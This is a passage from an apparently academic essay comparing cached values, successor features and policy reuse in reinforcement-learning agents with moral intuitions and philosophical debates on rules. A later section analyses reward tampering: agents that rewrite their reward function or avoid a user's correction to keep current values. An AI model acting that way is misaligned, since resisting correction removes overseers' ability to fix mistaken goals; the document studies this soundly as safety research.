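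The record also lets a person work out in advance which changes would reverse a choice, which would be impossible from two cached totals. For example, the commuter's route past the first café is 2 units longer than the direct one and brings three-star coffee. With a distance weight of −1.5 and no interest in food, the commuter stops at the café only if coffee is worth more than 1 per star.

### The case against it

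Successor features contain old conclusions too, because they predict what will happen if the agent follows a policy it learned under earlier weights. In the x, y, z example, the agent therefore got a return of 1.8 when it could have got 9.

The features were also set before the agent's values changed, so the agent could respond perfectly to every possible set of reward weights w and still miss a new concern for quiet that the features don't represent. When a passage closes, the agent's actions may no longer serve its values, even though those values haven't changed.

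The design therefore changes which stored conclusions can become outdated. A caching agent stores a judgement of how good each action is, while a successor-feature agent stores judgements about how to behave later and which features to measure.

### Moral intuitions as cached values

People sometimes keep to a moral rule when the usual reasons for it are absent. The psychologist Cushman (2013) suggests that some moral intuitions are cached action values. His main example is a pair of dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. A large majority approve of flipping the switch, but only a small minority approve of pushing.

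On this account, planning favours saving the five whether that requires pushing someone or flipping a switch. Caching gives only pushing a low value, because pushing people has usually led to distress and punishment, while flipping switches has not.

Cushman supports this with an experiment on pretend harm. People's blood vessels constricted more, a sign of aversion, when they performed acts such as firing a fake gun at someone or hitting a plastic doll against a table than when they watched the same acts or made similar harmless movements. In another study, people rated how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and about seeing a football player break a leg. Aversion to harmful actions strongly predicted their rejection of sacrifices in moral dilemmas, even when two years separated the tasks. Aversion to harmful outcomes was a weak predictor at best.

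The account may also explain why people judge poisoning someone more harshly than withholding an antidote. Cached values are attached mainly to actions, so doing nothing may trigger no strong negative value. Brain scans gave some support for this, since activity in regions involved in deliberate control rose with people's condemnation of harmful omissions but not of harmful actions.

*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) adds a third influence, an automatic tendency to hold back when something bad seems likely. The account fits three earlier findings. People with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which may combine cached and planned values, are less likely to reject harming someone through physical contact. Raising serotonin makes people more likely to reject harmful sacrifices, and so does stress, which shifts control from planning to caching. But researchers had already used the brain-damage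 and serotonin results to support an older division between emotion and reasoning, so those two results are not specific evidence for cached values.

The pretend-harm experiment has a similar limit. A fake gun changes what follows from pulling the trigger, but not how bad an injury would be. Someone with successor features might still predict the injury that usually follows, give it a negative weight and feel the same aversion. A test of cached values would have to change how much people mind an outcome while the action still leads to it. Researchers have done this with rats by training them to press a lever for food, feeding them until they want no more, and returning them to the lever. Under some conditions the rats keep pressing, as expected if they rely on cached values, but under others their behaviour fits planning better.

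*Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) raises three objections to Cushman's proposal. First, people learn to dislike many actions without judging them morally wrong, so moral judgement must involve something more than learned dislike. Second, a central prediction of the proposal is that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgements when all else is equal, but there is little evidence that they do. Third, explaining the role of intention requires unsupported assumptions. Cushman treats adopting the goal "harm a person" as a mental action with a cached value, and a person must adopt that goal to cause harm as a means to an end but not as a side effect.

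*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* reports an exploratory result that modestly supports the proposal. People who more strongly rejected harming one person to help others tended to rely more on cached values when learning to avoid harming someone (correlation 0.37, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.62). This doesn't address the objection about learning histories, because it concerns differences in how people learn rather than in what they had been rewarded or punished for.

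If moral intuitions are cached values, they need not be permanent. Crockett points out that people could simulate an action's present consequences and use the imagined results to retrain its cached value. The automatic tendency to hold back would be harder to change because it is fixed.

### When a rule should yield

Philosophers have debated whether people should follow a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good. Utilitarianism is the view that the rightness of actions depends on their consequences. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) argues that we should judge each action by its own consequences and treat moral rules as rules of thumb. He opposes the version of utilitarianism in which we judge most actions by rules and use consequences only to choose the rules.

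Smart imagines a rule that gives the best result in 99 per cent of cases. He calls it "superstitious rule-worship" to keep the rule when you know that breaking it would be better this time and have good reason to trust your calculation. He compares the rule to a nautical almanac, a book of ready-made calculations for sailors. Suppose the almanac is right 99 per cent of the time and a long calculation is always right. A sailor with no time to calculate should use the almanac, but it would be absurd to do the calculation and then ignore it.

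The answer changes if the calculation may also be wrong. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent of the almanac's. Then only the almanac is right in 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95 per cent of cases, and only the calculation is right in 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95 per cent. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the almanac about 84 per cent of the time. If the calculation were right 99.9 per cent of the time, it would be the correct one in about 91 per cent of these cases, and the sailor should trust it instead.

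Smart gives two practical reasons for relying on rules. People may have no time to weigh the consequences, as when they see someone drowning. They may also weigh them with bias, as when a person considering divorce exaggerates their own unhappiness and underestimates the harm to their children. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* proposes that people learn from experience when to follow rules and when to weigh consequences, since each method fails in different situations.

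### What the cost of thinking excuses

Defenders of stored conclusions can say that working everything out again for each decision takes too much time and effort. Railton (1984) points out in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality* that even deciding how long to think takes thought. Someone who tried to calculate the best amount of time for every decision would first have to calculate how long to spend on that calculation, and so on. A habit of giving more time to important choices avoids this regress.

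Suppose a stored conclusion has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a wrong choice loses 50 units of reward, and working out the right choice again reduces reward by 2 units. Using the stored conclusion loses 0.5 units on average, so the agent should use it. If the agent's values change so often that the chance of error rises to 10 per cent, the average loss is 5 units and the agent should recalculate.

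This argument is a better justification for reusing a policy library than for caching action values. Applying new weights to stored predictions takes very little computation, so an agent that expects its weights to change saves little by storing only totals. Finding new policies for every change in the weights may take millions of steps, which is a serious reason to reuse old ones.

Storing conclusions is reasonable when values change slowly compared with how often the agent uses them, when errors do little harm, or when recalculation is slow or unreliable. The agent also needs some way to notice that a conclusion is out of date.

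The philosopher R. M. Hare proposed one way to keep action tied to values. In everyday life, people often lack time and information, so they follow simple principles from their upbringing. They choose those principles and settle conflicts between them at another level, which he called critical thinking. According to the London Review of Books review of his *Moral Thinking*, Hare thought people could justify or criticize their everyday principles only at this second level. For an artificial agent, training a policy library is loosely like critical thinking, and choosing from the library is like following everyday principles.

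McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes, so people would have to think critically very often and the rules would save much less effort. Reviewing rules only when they conflict can also miss an outdated rule that conflicts with no other. In the three-state chain, the caching agent compared an outdated value of 8.1 with a correct value of 5 and had no sign of the error. Large errors in predicted rewards or features would be a better reason to review stored policies, as would a calculation like Nemecek and Parr's, which puts an upper limit on how much a new policy could gain.

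### Good dispositions and wrong acts

Railton's answer is the "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to a life with the best consequences but does not calculate them at every choice. He imagines a husband, Juan, who ordinarily helps his wife Linda out of love, without asking whether this does the most good. But if Juan thought his way of life was morally indefensible, he would try to live differently. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition, and it resembles the test in this section but applies to a whole way of living as well as to single acts.

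Good dispositions will sometimes lead to wrong acts. Someone who always helps quickly in emergencies will occasionally make a mistake that a moment's thought would have prevented. The habit may still be worth having, because stopping to think would cause more harm overall. In another of Railton's examples, Juan pays for an extra trip to see Linda when she is low, although the money could have dug a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says the trip may be wrong even if Juan has the best character available to him. A less devoted Juan might become cynical and do less good over his lifetime.

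When a GPI agent misses the best action, its choice is likewise wrong by its present weights, but its library may still have been the best one available if learning the missing policy would have taken more resources than the likely gain justified. Juan, however, would change his way of life if it stopped being defensible, and an agent with a fixed library has no comparable way to revise its policies. It needs a procedure for learning new policies when the old ones serve its values badly.

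In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that Railton's answer does not rescue friendship. In their view, the problem involves not only a person's motives but also the conditions that govern a relationship, which help determine what kind of relationship it is. A friendship that would end whenever it stopped doing the most good may be a lesser friendship even if that never happens.

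If their argument is right, it is not always desirable for an agent to change its behaviour as soon as its weights change. A promise is useful partly because it holds when the promiser's other preferences change. An agent that follows its current weights will keep a promise only if promise-keeping is among its features and has enough weight.

### Does the agent have a reason to protect its weights?

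An agent that judges the future by its present values might try to stop anyone from changing them, because it can predict that acting on different values later would serve its present ones badly.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this with a grid that contains rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on squares that change its reward function.

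A standard agent that maximizes the rewards it will observe changes its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues consider agents that score all future states by their current reward function, a method they call current-reward-function optimization. Whether such an agent avoids the user depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it expects a correction to change its later actions, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it would always act on its current reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

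Suppose an agent values a rock at 1 and a diamond at 0. It can enter a storeroom by a short route, which passes a switch that swaps these values, or by a longer route that avoids the switch. In the room it can take one rock or one diamond. It takes the item one step after choosing the short route, or two steps after choosing the long one. The discount factor is 0.9.

| How the agent values the routes | Short route | Long route | Choice |
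|---|---|---|---|
| By the weights in force when it takes the item | 0.9 | 0.81 | Short |
| By its present weights, expecting to act on the new ones after the switch | 0 | 0.81 | Long |
| By its present weights, assuming it will go on acting on them | 0.9 | 0.81 | Short |

Now suppose the switch is on the long route and sets both weights to 10. Only the agent in the top row would take the long route to reach the switch, because that route would then be worth 8.1.

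With a library of fixed policies, successor features and GPI match the bottom row. The agent scores actions by its present weights, w, and predicts their results as if it will follow a stored policy however w later changes. If no feature records the weights, two actions that differ only in their effect on the weights have the same successor features and so the same value. The agent then has no reason to protect or change its weights.

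This result depends on how the agent learns its predictions. Suppose it has passed the switch several times and then taken a diamond. If its learning rule uses the action it took next, the successor features of the short route become (0, 0.9) for rocks and diamonds. Under its original weights this route is worth 0, so the agent now avoids the switch. If the rule instead uses the stored rock-seeking policy's action, the prediction remains (0.9, 0). Everitt and colleagues cite analyses that suggest a similar difference between two standard learning methods, SARSA and Q-learning. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action taken, may account for later changes of reward, while Q-learning may not.

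Leaving w out of the features is also not enough if the weights affect the world in other ways. Suppose a guard can see the agent's weights and locks the storeroom against agents that value rocks. Changing the weights then changes how many rocks the agent can expect, so the features it records give it a reason to tamper with the weights. Everitt and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming the reward function has no direct effect on the environment. They also assume rewards depend only on states of the world, not on later reward functions. A learned feature that responded to a display of the weights could break this second assumption.

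An agent with no reason to protect its weights will not guard them against accidents either. It might pass a faulty switch because that route is shorter. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

Such an agent also has no reason to seek a correction. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that treats information from the user as evidence about the reward function the user intended. If that agent trusts the information, it visits the user as soon as possible. A GPI agent would visit the user only if its present weights rewarded the visit.

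### Following the weights when they are wrong

The agent that avoids the user and gathers rocks follows its reward function exactly. If that function had rewarded diamonds, the agent would have gathered diamonds. It passes the counterfactual test and still does what nobody wanted, because the test covers only the link between the weights and the action, not whether the weights match what people want.

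A closer link between weights and action makes mistakes in the weights take effect sooner. If someone enters −1 for food instead of 1, an agent with successor features may start avoiding food on its next step. A caching agent would go on collecting food until it had received enough penalties to change its stored values. This delay would be useful here because, as Smart argued, an old rule can be more reliable than a calculation with biased inputs. A designer could therefore have the agent ask for confirmation when new weights would reverse many of its established choices.

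Some values may have no correct weights. Cushman (2015) notes that people often feel morality as an absolute constraint, unlike their ordinary concerns, although moral decisions seem to use similar mechanisms. A weighted sum has no absolute constraints. Suppose an agent can gain at most 1 per step, γ is 0.9, and causing a particular harm has a weight of −1,000. Its total gain cannot exceed 10, so it will never take an action that is sure to cause the harm on the next step. But a 0.5 per cent chance of the harm reduces its expected total by 5, so it will accept that risk for a gain of 6.
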